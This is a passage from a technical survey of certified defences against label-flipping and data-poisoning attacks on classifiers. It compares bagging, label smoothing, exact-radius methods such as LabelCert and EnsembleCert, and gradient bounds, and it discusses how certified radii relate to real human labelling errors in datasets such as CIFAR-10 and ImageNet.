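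Unlike SS-DPA, bagging must estimate vote shares by sampling, but this reduces the radius much less than it does in label smoothing. With 1,000 unanimous votes and 99.9% confidence, the defender can claim a vote share of about 99.3%. For bags of 30 MNIST images, this certifies 1,343 altered examples, compared with 1,370 for infinitely many unanimous votes. In label smoothing with two classes and q = 0.4, 1,000 unanimous retrainings certify only 22 flips. The bagging radius depends on the gap between the vote shares, not on how close to zero the probability of a wrong vote is.

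The bagging certificate covers attackers who can replace a whole example, both input and label. Its formula gives no larger radius against attackers who can only flip labels, even though they are weaker.

### Adding random flips to the bags

Bagging certificates assume that an attacker controls the vote of every bag containing an altered example. If the defender also adds noise to the examples in each bag, the altered ones become harder to tell from the rest, and the certificate may still be able to count some of those bags' votes. BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) does this by randomly changing features and labels. It treats the label as one more feature, so its certificates against label changes require labels and features to have the same number of possible values and the same flip probability. With black-and-white pixels, for example, it cannot certify label changes in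 a ten-class task.

Rose and Oprea remove this restriction by choosing the noise on inputs and labels separately. They limit how many training examples the attacker can alter, how far it can move each training input, whether it can change that input's label, and how far it can move the test input. The table compares what each certificate allows the attacker to change.

| Method | In each altered training example | In the test input |
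|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | The label | Nothing |
| Bagging | The label and the whole input | Nothing |
| BagFlip | A limited number of features, counting the label as one | A limited number of features |
| Rose and Oprea | The label, and the input up to a chosen distance | The input up to a chosen distance |

If the defender keeps the whole training set and adds noise only to the labels, the framework reduces to label smoothing. It then gives the tight bound, but the defender has to estimate the vote share by retraining.

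To handle random bags, Rose and Oprea group them by the number s of altered examples they contain. For an attacker who only flips labels, each group is a small label-smoothing problem with s attacked labels. Its effect on the vote is the quantity $H_s(\beta)$ from the privacy argument. Averaging over the groups gives a bound for any β of at least 1:

$$H(\beta) \le \sum_{s=1}^{m} \binom{m}{s}\left(\frac{r}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{r}{n}\right)^{m-s} H_s(\beta).$$

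As before, the majority is safe while β(1 − p) + H(β) is below one half.

Suppose a defender draws bags of 30 from the 13,007 labels of MNIST 1/7 and gets a vote share of 99%. Without noise, the bagging condition certifies 288 flips, or 2.2% of the labels. If the defender also flips each label in a bag with probability 0.1, one attacked label can make a noisy bag at most nine times as probable. Setting β = 9 makes $H_1$ zero, and the formula certifies about 775 flips, or 6%.

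However, the noise would also make the vote closer. If the vote share fell to 95%, the radius would be about 345, and at roughly 90% the advantage over bagging without noise would disappear. The vote share could easily fall that far on a difficult task, because each network would be trained on 30 labels, with three of them wrong on average.

The same noise hides a flipped label much less effectively when there are ten classes. If a label keeps its value 90% of the time, each wrong class appears with probability 1/90, so one attacked label can make a noisy bag up to 81 times more probable. This may help explain why label noise improved Rose and Oprea's certificates only in two-class tasks.

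Their label-flipping experiments also let the attacker alter the images. The attacker could change the label of each altered training example and move its pixels by a Euclidean distance of up to 1 on the MNIST tasks or 0.5 on the CIFAR-10 tasks, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The test image stayed unchanged. The defender added Gaussian noise to the pixels and left each label unchanged with probability 0.9.

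On MNIST 1/7, heavy noise extended the certificates to attackers who alter 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images. Label smoothing certified 75% of the same test images against 500 label flips, but only for an attacker who could not alter pixels. Its base learner also used features trained on other digits, while Rose and Oprea trained their networks from scratch.

They also tested backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the test image and some training images, by up to the same distances, but leaves the labels correct. On MNIST 1/7, their method kept over 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training images altered. An earlier defence that adds Gaussian noise to the whole training set certified almost nothing once more than 0.5% were altered. However, a constant classifier would score about 50% on this task.

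## Exact radii and how much smoothing leaves uncertified

Ridge regression scores a test point by a weighted sum of the training labels. A defender can find the exact radius for such a learner by sorting the labels and adding up the largest weights, without noise or probability bounds. Comparing this radius with the smoothed certificate shows what the random flips contribute.

### Counting the flips directly

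Take a prediction of class 1, so that the score $s = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i$ is at least one half. Flipping label i lowers the score by

$$g_i = (2y_i - 1)\,\alpha_i,$$

which is $\alpha_i$ if the label is 1 and $-\alpha_i$ if it is 0. To change the prediction, the attacker needs a total drop of more than $s - \tfrac12$. The greedy attack sorts the labels by $g_i$ and flips the largest first until the prediction changes. If that takes k flips, the exact radius is k − 1.

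No other attack needs fewer flips. Each drop depends only on its own label, so the drops from several flips add up, and no set of m flips can lower the score by more than the sum of the m largest drops. If the k − 1 largest drops together are too small, so are the drops from any other k − 1 flips. Smaller sets also fall short, because the first k drops are all positive. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove this for kernel methods and note that sorting takes most of the computation, about n log n steps.

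Suppose five training labels are all 1 and have weights 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, so the score is 1. Flipping the first label lowers the score to 0.7, and also flipping the second lowers it to 0.45. Two flips change the prediction, so the exact radius is 1. With five equal weights of 0.2, two flips leave a score of 0.6 and it takes a third to change the prediction, so the exact radius is 2.

A prediction of class 0 works the same way with the signs reversed, except that flipping labels cannot always change it. If the ridge penalty is so strong that the positive weights add up to less than one half, no label assignment can produce a prediction of class 1. The exact radius is then infinite, as for a constant classifier.

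### What random flips add to a weighted sum

The greedy order is also the worst attack on the smoothed classifier. Suppose two labels are 1 and the attacker can flip only one. In noisy copies where the two labels match, the choice makes no difference. In the rest, one label is 1 and the other is 0, and flipping the heavier label makes it more likely to be the 0, which gives a lower score. Rosenfeld and colleagues reach the same conclusion. A defender can therefore find the smoothed classifier's exact radius by flipping labels in this order and checking the vote after each flip.

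With five labels there are only 32 noisy copies to check. The table gives the results for three sets of weights at q = 0.4, again with every label equal to 1.

| Weights | Exact radius, no smoothing | Exact radius, smoothed | Vote share | Tight bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 69.4% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 each | 2 | 2 | 68.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4, then 0.15 each | 1 | 0 | 63.6% | 0 | 0 |

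Smoothing reduces the exact radius in the last row and does not increase it in any other. Flipping the label with weight 0.4 leaves the base learner with a score of 0.6, but only 46.8% of the noisy copies still give class 1. The certificates also rank the first two learners in the wrong order. The learner with equal weights withstands more flips, but the KL formula certifies no flips for it and one for the learner with uneven weights.

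With thousands of labels and no dominant weights, the noisy score stays close to its average, so the majority vote nearly always matches the prediction given by that average. If the weights add up to 1, random flips never move the average past one half. Smoothing therefore hardly changes the prediction for any label assignment, or the exact radius.

If the weights add up to less than 1, smoothing raises the score required to predict class 1, which makes predictions of class 1 easier to attack and predictions of class 0 harder. Take 1,000 labels with a weight of 0.00098 each. When all of them are 1, the exact radius falls from 489 without smoothing to about 450 with q = 0.4. When all of them are 0, the radius rises from 510 to about 550.

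For least-squares learners, then, smoothing mostly gives a looser bound on robustness they already had. This argument depends on the prediction being a sum of the training labels with fixed weights. A deep network retrained on every noisy copy of the labels has no such fixed label weights, and averaging many of these networks might well make the prediction more stable.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

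Rosenfeld and colleagues attacked their own classifier by flipping labels in the greedy order. On MNIST 1/7, accuracy under attack was less than ten percentage points above certified accuracy, and the gap narrowed as q decreased. On Dogfish, the attacks succeeded about equally often at every q, as one would expect if smoothing hardly changes the predictor. The attack results were also close to the certificates, especially at small q. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to the Chernoff bound and expect true robustness to be closer to the attack results than to the certificates.

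The small gap is hard to reconcile with the KL formula in their published algorithm. From the same vote share, the tight bound certifies about twice as many flips as the KL formula, and no attack within that limit can change the outcome of the true vote. On MNIST 1/7 at q = 0.3, certified accuracy is 74.7% at 500 flips, so roughly 75% of the test images should remain correct under any attack with almost 1,000 flips. Certified accuracy at 1,000 flips is 57.3%, which implies a gap of about 17 points or more.

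The trend with q is also odd. In the earlier example with 1,000 spam labels, the tight radius approaches the exact radius as q falls, while the KL radius never gets much beyond half the exact radius. The gap may have exceeded ten points in places, or the published radii may have come from a tighter calculation than the printed formula. In the second case, the tight bound would not double the published radii, and smoothing would leave rather little uncertified on these two tasks.

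Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested the smoothed linear classifier on CIFAR-10, both alone and as the base classifier in partition ensembles. Trained alone on the whole data set, it had much higher certified accuracy than the ensembles. Their experiments don't show how the same linear classifier would do without smoothing, which requires an exact count on the same features. The absolute radii are also uncertain, since they may come from the two-class formula.

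### Exact certificates for wide networks

Greedy sorting fails for most learners because flipping one label changes how much the others count. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduces LabelCert, a method that handles this for very wide neural networks. It relies on an equivalence similar to the one with kernel regression. An infinitely wide network trained on the SVM's loss function makes the same predictions as an SVM that uses the neural tangent kernel.

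Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let $Q_{ij}$ be the similarity between training examples i and j. The SVM gives a new input x the score $\sum_i a_i y_i Q_{xi}$ and predicts its sign. Training chooses the coefficients $a_i$, each between 0 and a cap C, to minimize

$$-\sum_i a_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, y_i y_j\, Q_{ij}.$$

A smaller C means stronger regularization.

The attacker's problem has two levels because the SVM retrains after every choice of labels. The training problem is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions) describes its solutions exactly. LabelCert adds these conditions as constraints, which leaves a single optimization over the labels and the SVM's coefficients. It then replaces each product of a label and a coefficient with linear inequalities that have the same solutions.

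The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training label has three yes-or-no variables, one for the label itself and two that record whether its coefficient is at 0 or at C. A solver looks for the labels within the flip budget that push the score furthest towards the other class. If the score keeps its sign with those labels, the prediction is certified. Otherwise, the solver has found a successful attack.

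The required computation can grow exponentially with the number of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues trained most of their graph networks on ten labelled nodes per class. Gosch and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 40 labels in two-class tasks, while Mohgaonkar and colleagues put it at a few hundred training points.

On the two-class version of Cora-ML, a budget of 5% is one flip out of 20 labels. With one flip, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the most robust graph network, 52.8% for GraphSAGE, another type of graph network, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links between papers. With four flips, no model had any certifiable predictions. The differences at one flip reflect the models themselves, because the certificates are exact. With a looser method, part of the difference could come from how well the bound fits each model, as with the first two rows of the five-label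 table.

LabelCert can also certify a whole test set against a single attack by finding the one set of flips that changes the most predictions. With four flips on Cora-ML, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same for every graph network that Sabanayagam and colleagues plotted, although an attack aimed at any one prediction could have changed it. This figure includes incorrect predictions that stayed the same, so it is not a certified accuracy.

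The share of unchanged predictions then levelled off. For one standard graph network, it was the same with five flips as with four. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not establish why. The best attack may make the classifier nearly constant, which in a two-class task would leave the predictions for one class unchanged.

An exact certificate gives the true radius of one model, but a different model may be more robust. This is why the partition ensemble of Gosch and colleagues could certify slightly more of Cora-ML than LabelCert did at a 10% budget.

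### When the weights stop depending on the labels

The exponential cost comes from the coefficients, which change whenever a label does. Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove that dependence in a method called ScaLabelCert. They choose C small enough that

$$C \cdot \max_i \sum_j |Q_{ij}| \le 1.$$

Increasing a coefficient $a_i$ changes the training objective at a rate of at most $C\sum_j |Q_{ij}| - 1$, which is zero or negative under this condition. The objective therefore reaches its minimum when every coefficient equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The score becomes $C\sum_i y_i Q_{xi}$, a weighted sum with fixed weights, so greedy sorting gives the exact radius. Kernel regression does not need this condition, because its weights are fixed at any level of regularization.

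With more than two classes, each class's score is the total weight of the examples with its label. The attacker picks a rival class and tries to close the gap to the winner. If an example has positive weight w, relabelling it from the winner to the rival closes the gap by 2w, and relabelling it from a third class to the rival closes it by w. The algorithm sorts these reductions, counts the flips needed for each rival and takes the smallest count. If a third class overtakes both first, the prediction has already changed, and the count for that class is no larger.

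Having more classes does not shrink this radius the way it shrinks a smoothed one, because the exact count involves no noise.

On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues report non-trivial certified accuracy for up to 1,000 label flips (2% of the training labels) with a single model trained on the whole data set. Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 classifiers can certify against at most 500 flips.

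The neural network behind this result has no nonlinear activation in its hidden layer, so its kernel is proportional to the inner product of two SimCLR feature vectors, apart from any bias terms. With all coefficients equal and 5,000 training images per class, the model picks the class whose average feature vector has the largest inner product with the test image's feature vector. An attacker has to move those averages, and each label contributes very little to them.

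### Adding up exact counts across parts

EnsembleCert, from the same paper, uses exact flip counts for partition ensembles instead of the usual assumption that one flip can change any classifier's vote. For each part and each class, it first finds how many flips would make that part's classifier vote for that class. It then looks for the combination of changed votes that overturns the majority with the fewest total flips.

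Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2 for spam, and a tie goes to "not spam". Three changed votes produce a tie, so the usual certificate covers two flips. If the three least robust spam votes take 12, 15 and 20 flips to change, the attacker needs 47 flips, and the certified radius is 46.

With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote from the winner to a third class. This narrows the winner's lead over the runner-up by one vote instead of two, but may take fewer flips. Choosing the best combination of these moves is a knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves in time proportional to the square of the number of parts. Computing how many flips are needed to make a classifier predict a particular class can be intractable, so EnsembleCert uses upper and lower bounds on that number. In the experiments, the two bounds gave nearly the same ensemble radius.

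Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds on average with 50 parts and almost two minutes with 500.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues report the median number of flips that correctly classified test points can withstand. For strongly regularized kernel regression on CIFAR-10 (λ = 100), the median was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST with λ = 0.1, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With weak regularization on CIFAR-10 (λ = 0.01), the median instead grew almost in proportion to the number of parts. Using more parts leaves each classifier fewer labels to learn from, which makes a robust classifier less robust, but a classifier that one flip can overturn still benefits from being one of many.

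This median covers only correctly classified points, so it does not correspond to 50% certified accuracy. If a classifier gets 76% of the test images right, certified accuracy at the median radius is only 38%. The figure of 219 is therefore not comparable with the 175 flips at which Rosenfeld and colleagues certified half of all CIFAR-10 test images. Based on their published accuracies, the median over correctly classified images is between 200 and 300 flips, so smoothing may have done as well as the ten-part ensemble.

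Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 deep networks certified half of all test images against 392 flips, so its median certified radius over correctly classified images is at least 392, higher than that of either kernel regression ensemble. The comparison between ten parts and 1,000 shows that heavy splitting can hurt a strongly regularized learner, but it doesn't show that ten parts are better in general.

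Dropping the ensemble raised certified accuracy further in most of the comparisons that Mohgaonkar and colleagues plot. On MNIST 1/7, a single kernel regression still had close to 80% certified accuracy with enough label flips to reduce the best ensemble's to zero.

### The limits of exactness

For a real network, these certificates are only approximate. The difference between the outputs of a network of width w and the corresponding SVM is at most on the order of $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Widening a network from 1,000 to 100,000 units shrinks this expression only sixfold. The constant in the bound is unspecified, so a defender cannot tell whether a given network is wide enough for its certificate to hold.

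The condition on C gets stricter as the training set grows, because each added example increases the sum of similarities. If 50,000 examples have an average similarity of 0.5, C can be at most 1/25,000. Every training example then has the same influence apart from its similarity to the test point, so the SVM can no longer give more weight to informative examples near the boundary. Clean accuracy still stayed competitive on CIFAR-10. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not check this on MNIST, where the condition allows a C of around 100.

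### Bounds for networks of ordinary size

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* offers a certificate for finite-width networks that doesn't need an ensemble. Throughout training, the method keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value an allowed attack could produce. At each step, it bounds every example's gradient, adds the worst changes the attacker could cause in that batch, and widens the intervals to include the results. After training, a prediction is certified if the winning class has the highest score for all parameter values within the intervals.

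The flip budget applies to each batch, not to the whole training set. A budget of ten flips per batch over 20 batches covers 200 flips if they are spread evenly, but only ten if they all fall in the same batch.

The intervals are valid but often loose. The method assumes, for each parameter separately, that the attacker chose the flips that move that parameter most, but no single attack can do this for all parameters at once. This looseness builds up with each step, so useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data. Label flips widen the bounds especially in classification, because a label jumps all the way from 0 to 1. On a small two-class problem, allowing five label flips widened the bounds about as much as allowing slight changes to the features of 200 examples. Losses for more than two classes loosen the bounds further.

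On MNIST, the method beat label smoothing only for small numbers of flips, probably because smoothing has low clean accuracy on this data set. It never beat an ensemble of 3,000 classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared the method with ScaLabelCert, using a similar linear model trained for two passes, and ScaLabelCert certified far more.

The bounds work better when only the last layers of a network learn from the suspect labels. In one experiment, a network already trained on retinal scans learned to recognize a further disease from batches of 6,000 images. Its guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels per batch were flipped. The bounds can also supply the counts for EnsembleCert. In a test on CIFAR-10 with a few parts and finite linear networks, using the bounds certified substantially more than assuming, as is usual, that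 one flip changes a vote.

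## What the radius means when people's labels contain mistakes

People mislabel training examples even when nobody is attacking, and a certified radius covers their mistakes too, because the proof does not depend on why a label is wrong. Let Y be the labels in hand and Y* the correct ones. The centre of the certified region is Y, since the defender has no other labels to compute with. If at most r labels are wrong, Y* lies inside the region and

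$$g(Y^*) = g(Y).$$

As with an attack, the certificate does not show that this shared prediction is true.

If more than r labels are wrong, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction matches the one from correct labels. The defender can't tell from Y alone how many labels are wrong, so applying the certificate to honest mistakes requires an outside estimate of their number.

### Counting the mistakes

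Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, and the researchers compared the new labels with the originals, which they treat as essentially free of errors. A single worker's label was wrong for 17% to 18% of images, and the majority vote of the three was wrong for 9.03%. The researchers also built a deliberately bad set, CIFAR-10N-worst, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one and has an error rate of 40.21%. For CIFAR-100, where workers chose among 100 classes, a single worker's label was wrong for 40.20% of images.

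The published labels of standard benchmarks are usually more accurate. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined the test sets of ten benchmarks. Their software flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five workers reviewed each flagged example. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches.

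These rates are probably too low, because nobody checked the examples the software did not flag. For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the method found an error rate of 5.83%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators went through the same images, and the estimated rate was about 12%.

The estimated number of wrong labels in the table is the error rate multiplied by the size of the training set. Where only a test-set error rate exists, the estimate assumes that the training labels are equally reliable. The last column gives the certified accuracy of label smoothing against that many flips, using whichever flip probability from the earlier tables gives the highest accuracy at that number.

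| Training labels | Error rate | Wrong labels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1/7 | 0.15% | about 20 | 89–93% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 0.15% | 90 | 52–57% |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 0.54% | 270 | 25–45% |
| IMDB | 2.90% | 725 | at most 44% |
| CIFAR-10, vote of three workers | 9.03% | 4,515 | below 10% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17–18% | 8,600–9,100 | below 10% |
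| CIFAR-10N-worst | 40.21% | 20,105 | below 10% |

The certificates are useful for some predictions with the original CIFAR-10 labels. Levine and Feizi's partition ensemble certified half the test images against 392 flips, which is more than the estimated 270 errors in those labels. The certificates are useless with the workers' labels, because even the vote of three contains more than 4,000 errors, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues reached 1,000 flips on CIFAR-10 with exact counting.

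Better use of the same methods would not close this gap. To certify 4,515 flips, a partition ensemble would need parts of about five labels each, so most classifiers would train on no examples from at least half of the ten classes. At least 90% of the classifiers would also have to predict the same class.

All four CIFAR-10 rows use the same images, so the error rate depends on how people labelled them. For the original data set, students earned a fixed hourly wage to check images that a search engine had found for a given class. The workers in 2021 received three cents for ten images and had two minutes to label them.

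The radius also depends on the task. Label smoothing certified about two thirds of the MNIST 1/7 test images against 9% wrong labels, but people rarely confuse a one with a seven. Tasks where people make many labeling mistakes tend to have classes that are hard to tell apart, which also makes votes closer and radii smaller. One example is RVL-CDIP, a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed every document and found that about 10.5% (42,000) have wrong labels.

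Error rates also don't transfer between tasks that share images. An annotator who confuses two breeds of dog makes an error in ImageNet but not in Dogfish, where both breeds are labeled "dog".

### Why learners cope with random errors

Learning algorithms often work well with far more wrong labels than any certificate covers. Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If the base learner's score with correct labels is s and its weights add up to A, then the errors change the score to one with

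$$\text{average } (1-2e)\,s + eA, \qquad \text{variance } e(1-e)\sum_i \alpha_i^2.$$

The defender's random flips have the same effect at rate q, so here too the average never crosses one half when A is 1 and e is below 50%. The variance is small when the weight is spread over many labels.

Suppose that 25,500 of 50,000 equally weighted labels are 1 and the other 24,500 are 0, so the score is 0.51. An error rate of 9% produces about 4,500 wrong labels, but roughly 2,295 of them turn a 1 into a 0 and 2,205 turn a 0 into a 1. The number of 1s therefore falls by only about 90, and the average score falls to 0.5082. That is more than six standard deviations above one half, so the chance that the prediction changes is less than one in ten billion. An attacker who turns only 1s into 0s needs 501 flips to change the prediction.

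Uneven weights give the attacker a further advantage. In the earlier case, only 100 of the 1,000 labels have any weight. An error rate of 10% makes about 100 labels wrong, but on average only ten of these have weight. An attacker can choose to flip 51 labels that all have weight.

In the original 1,000-label example, every message is labelled spam and has the same weight. At an error rate of 40%, about 400 labels are wrong, far more than the 117 flips certified by the KL formula or the 218 certified by the tight bound. The majority still changes less than once in ten billion times, because at least 500 labels would have to be wrong. All flips have the same effect, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing which labels to flip, and the gap between 117 and 400 comes entirely from the looseness of the certificate.

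### The vote share as a measure of stability

The defender calculates the vote share p under independent label flips at rate q, so p is also the probability that the prediction survives independent human errors at that rate. The radius derived from p is a much smaller number of labels than such errors would typically change, because it must hold for the worst possible set of errors.

In the published CIFAR-10 results for q = 0.1, each noisy copy has an average of 5,000 wrong labels, slightly more than in the vote of three workers. Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 68.8% of test images against ten flips. By the KL formula for ten classes, a radius of ten requires the chance of a wrong vote to be below about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. So for more than two thirds of the test images, 5,000 random errors would almost never change a correct prediction, even though the certificates for many of these images cover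 only a few dozen or a few hundred errors chosen by an attacker.

To assess the effect of human error, a defender should compute p at the measured error rate, not at the q that gives the largest radius. On Dogfish, q = 0.0001 gave the best radii, and the vote share at that setting describes training sets with an average of 0.18 wrong labels. With ridge regression, repeating the calculation at another rate takes only a few more Newton steps per test point. The resulting Chernoff bound is a lower limit on p, which is enough to show that a prediction is stable.

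The vote share p describes the effect of adding new errors to the current labels, whereas the defender wants to know the effect of undoing existing errors. With two classes, the two probabilities are equal if every assignment of correct labels was equally likely beforehand. Real labels depend on the inputs, so in practice p is only an approximation. It may often be a cautious one, because existing errors have already moved the score closer to one half and the calculation shrinks the margin again.

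### When the errors are not independent

The vote share is reliable only to the extent that label errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Wei and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 and found that human errors violate it in several ways.

The workers confused trucks and automobiles with each other far more often than they confused most other pairs of classes, and they tended to mistake animals for other animals. They also mislabeled some images within a class more often than others. When Wei and colleagues grouped the images of each class into five clusters by appearance, the pattern of errors differed between clusters by much more than chance would explain.

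To measure the effect, researchers trained the same kind of network on labels with human errors and on labels with simulated ones. The simulation matched how often workers confused each pair of classes, but placed the errors on random images within each class. The table gives accuracy on the test set.

| Training labels | Error rate | Human errors | Simulated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0% | 92.9% | – |
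| Vote of three | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17–18% | 85.0–86.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10N-worst | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

When 9% of the labels were wrong, simulated errors lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while human errors lowered it by about five. The network also memorized wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors. Wei and colleagues attribute this to people mislabeling misleading or ambiguous images, where the wrong labels follow a pattern that the network can learn.

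Methods designed for noisy labels remove most of the damage. One of them, Divide-Mix, trains two networks, selects the labels that look clean and uses the remaining images separately. It reached 95.0% accuracy with the vote of three and 92.6% with CIFAR-10N-worst. These average accuracies don't guarantee any single prediction, but they show that a learner can do well with thousands of human errors in its training set.

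In a weighted sum, label errors on images similar to the test point are more dangerous because those images often have the largest weights. The earlier filter takes the majority label of the 101 messages most similar to the new one. If 1% of all labels are wrong at random, about one of those 101 labels is wrong, but if the same 1% consists of online receipts that users mistook for spam, all 101 may be wrong for a new receipt.

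The exact radius is still 50, the largest possible for this filter, because all 101 labels agree. The true labels differ from the given ones in at least 101 places, so they lie well outside the certified region. A large radius shows that the training labels strongly support the prediction, but those labels may be wrong.

Errors also come in groups when one person labels many examples. Suppose the labels fall into blocks, one per annotator, and each annotator gets either everything right or, with probability e, everything wrong. With $g_i$ for the amount by which flipping label i lowers the score, the variance becomes

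$$e(1-e)\sum_{b}\Big(\sum_{i \in b} g_i\Big)^2.$$

If errors are independent, each block b is a single label and this reduces to the earlier formula. With equal weights and larger blocks whose labels all agree, the variance grows in proportion to the block size. Suppose ten annotators each supply 100 of the 1,000 spam labels, and each gets all 100 wrong with probability 0.4. The expected number of wrong labels is still 400, but the chance that at least 500 are wrong, enough to tie or change the majority, is now about 37%.

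The radius means the same thing here, because a certificate against r flips holds however the errors depend on one another. In this example, the KL radius of 117 covers the errors of one careless annotator, the tight radius of 218 covers those of two, and the exact radius of 499 covers those of four.

No real annotator is this extreme, but quality varies. Wei and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into ten random batches. Individual workers' labels were wrong for about 13% of images in batch 5 and 23% to 28% in batch 3. Since the split was random, the difference must come mostly from the workers, and the researchers suspect that more of those on batch 3 deliberately gave careless answers. The 747 workers labelled 201 images each on average, but a quarter of them labelled 30 or fewer.

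Having several people label each image helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three workers erred independently at the observed rates, their majority vote would be wrong for 8.3% of images if they always chose the same wrong class, and for about 6% if they spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. The actual rate was 9.03%, which suggests that the workers tended to err on the same images. Volkov and colleagues say more generally that majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

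An unclear guideline can also change many labels together. RVL-CDIP came without definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach had to write criteria before counting errors. By those criteria, 1.5% of the documents labelled as resumes were mislabelled, compared with 31.3% of those labelled as letters. An error rate averaged over all categories is of little use for judging a prediction that depends mainly on letters.

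Volkov and colleagues started with guidelines they thought were adequate, but had to revise them repeatedly while annotators were working. For example, they had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a face in a mirror counts as a face. Each decision determines the labels of every image it applies to, so the number of errors in a data set depends partly on which rule the auditor adopts.

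### When there is no single true label

Some examples have more than one acceptable label. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of ImageNet validation images contain objects from several classes, and another 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. In CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish. The original label is "flatfish", but the workers often chose "man".

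Reviewers who reject a label may not agree on a better one. A majority of the workers chose the software's suggested replacement for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, but for only 173 of the 725 confirmed errors in the IMDB film reviews. For the other 552 reviews, the workers could not agree whether the review was positive or negative.

Such data has no single Y* that the certified region could contain. A certificate still guarantees the same prediction for every acceptable assignment within r flips of the given labels. But if a third of the labels could reasonably be different, many acceptable assignments will lie outside any region certified so far.

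Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, start from the set of alternatives instead. They ask which training sets could plausibly have resulted if people had collected or labelled the data differently, and call a prediction robust if every one of those training sets leads to it. For labels, three choices define the set:

- the largest number k of labels that may be wrong;
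- how far each label may change;
- which examples may have wrong labels at all.

A certified region is the case where k equals r, any label may be wrong, and a wrong label may change to any class. Limiting which labels may be wrong and how they may change lets the defender use what is known about the errors. For example, if a company suspects that it has underpaid women by up to $10,000 a year, the set contains every version of its salary records in which some women earn up to $10,000 more and the men's salaries stay the same.

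For ridge regression, Meyer and colleagues find the worst member of the set exactly. They use the same greedy order as an exact radius calculation, but skip labels that are not allowed to change. The table gives the percentage of test predictions that no allowed set of errors can alter, when any label may be wrong. Besides MNIST 1/7, the two tasks are predicting from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, and predicting whether a lender approved a mortgage.

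| Labels that may be wrong | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 93.9 | 79.4 | 61.3 | 33.7 | 0.4 |
| Income | 91.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| MNIST 1/7 | 98.3 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 60.8 | 13.1 |

If 1% of the labels are wrong, the most damaging choice of errors could reverse almost half of the income predictions. These figures are exact for models that the researchers tuned for accuracy, so improving them would take a more robust learner rather than a tighter proof. On MNIST 1/7, Rosenfeld and colleagues certified 74.7% of test images against 3.8% wrong labels, using different features and their own ridge penalty. Meyer and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty made more predictions robust but somewhat reduced accuracy.

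Restricting which labels can be wrong changes the result a great deal. When any 12% of the income labels could be wrong, no prediction was robust. When only Black people's labels could change, and only from low income to high, over 95% of predictions were robust, largely because Black people made up fewer than 2% of the examples. When the researchers instead assumed that some White people's high incomes were the mistake, just over 60% of predictions were robust. Both assumptions are ways to describe racial bias in pay, and we can't tell from the data which one is right.

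The remaining fragile predictions are also unevenly distributed between groups. Restricting the allowed errors to Black people's labels made predictions much more robust for White people but only slightly more robust for Black people. Errors confined to one group's labels mostly affect other members of that group, as with the receipts in the spam example.

Meyer and colleagues still consider the worst case within the set. They say the most important technical direction for future work is a probabilistic version, which would measure the proportion of plausible training sets that change a given prediction. 1 − p already gives that proportion for a simple model of human error, in which labels flip independently at rate q and each training set is weighted by its probability. A more realistic calculation could flip each label at a rate that depends on its class, annotator or difficulty. If errors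 remain independent given these rates, the Chernoff bound still splits into one factor per label, and the computation is no harder. The resulting p would measure stability, but the radius formulas would no longer apply without changes.

### Errors in the test labels

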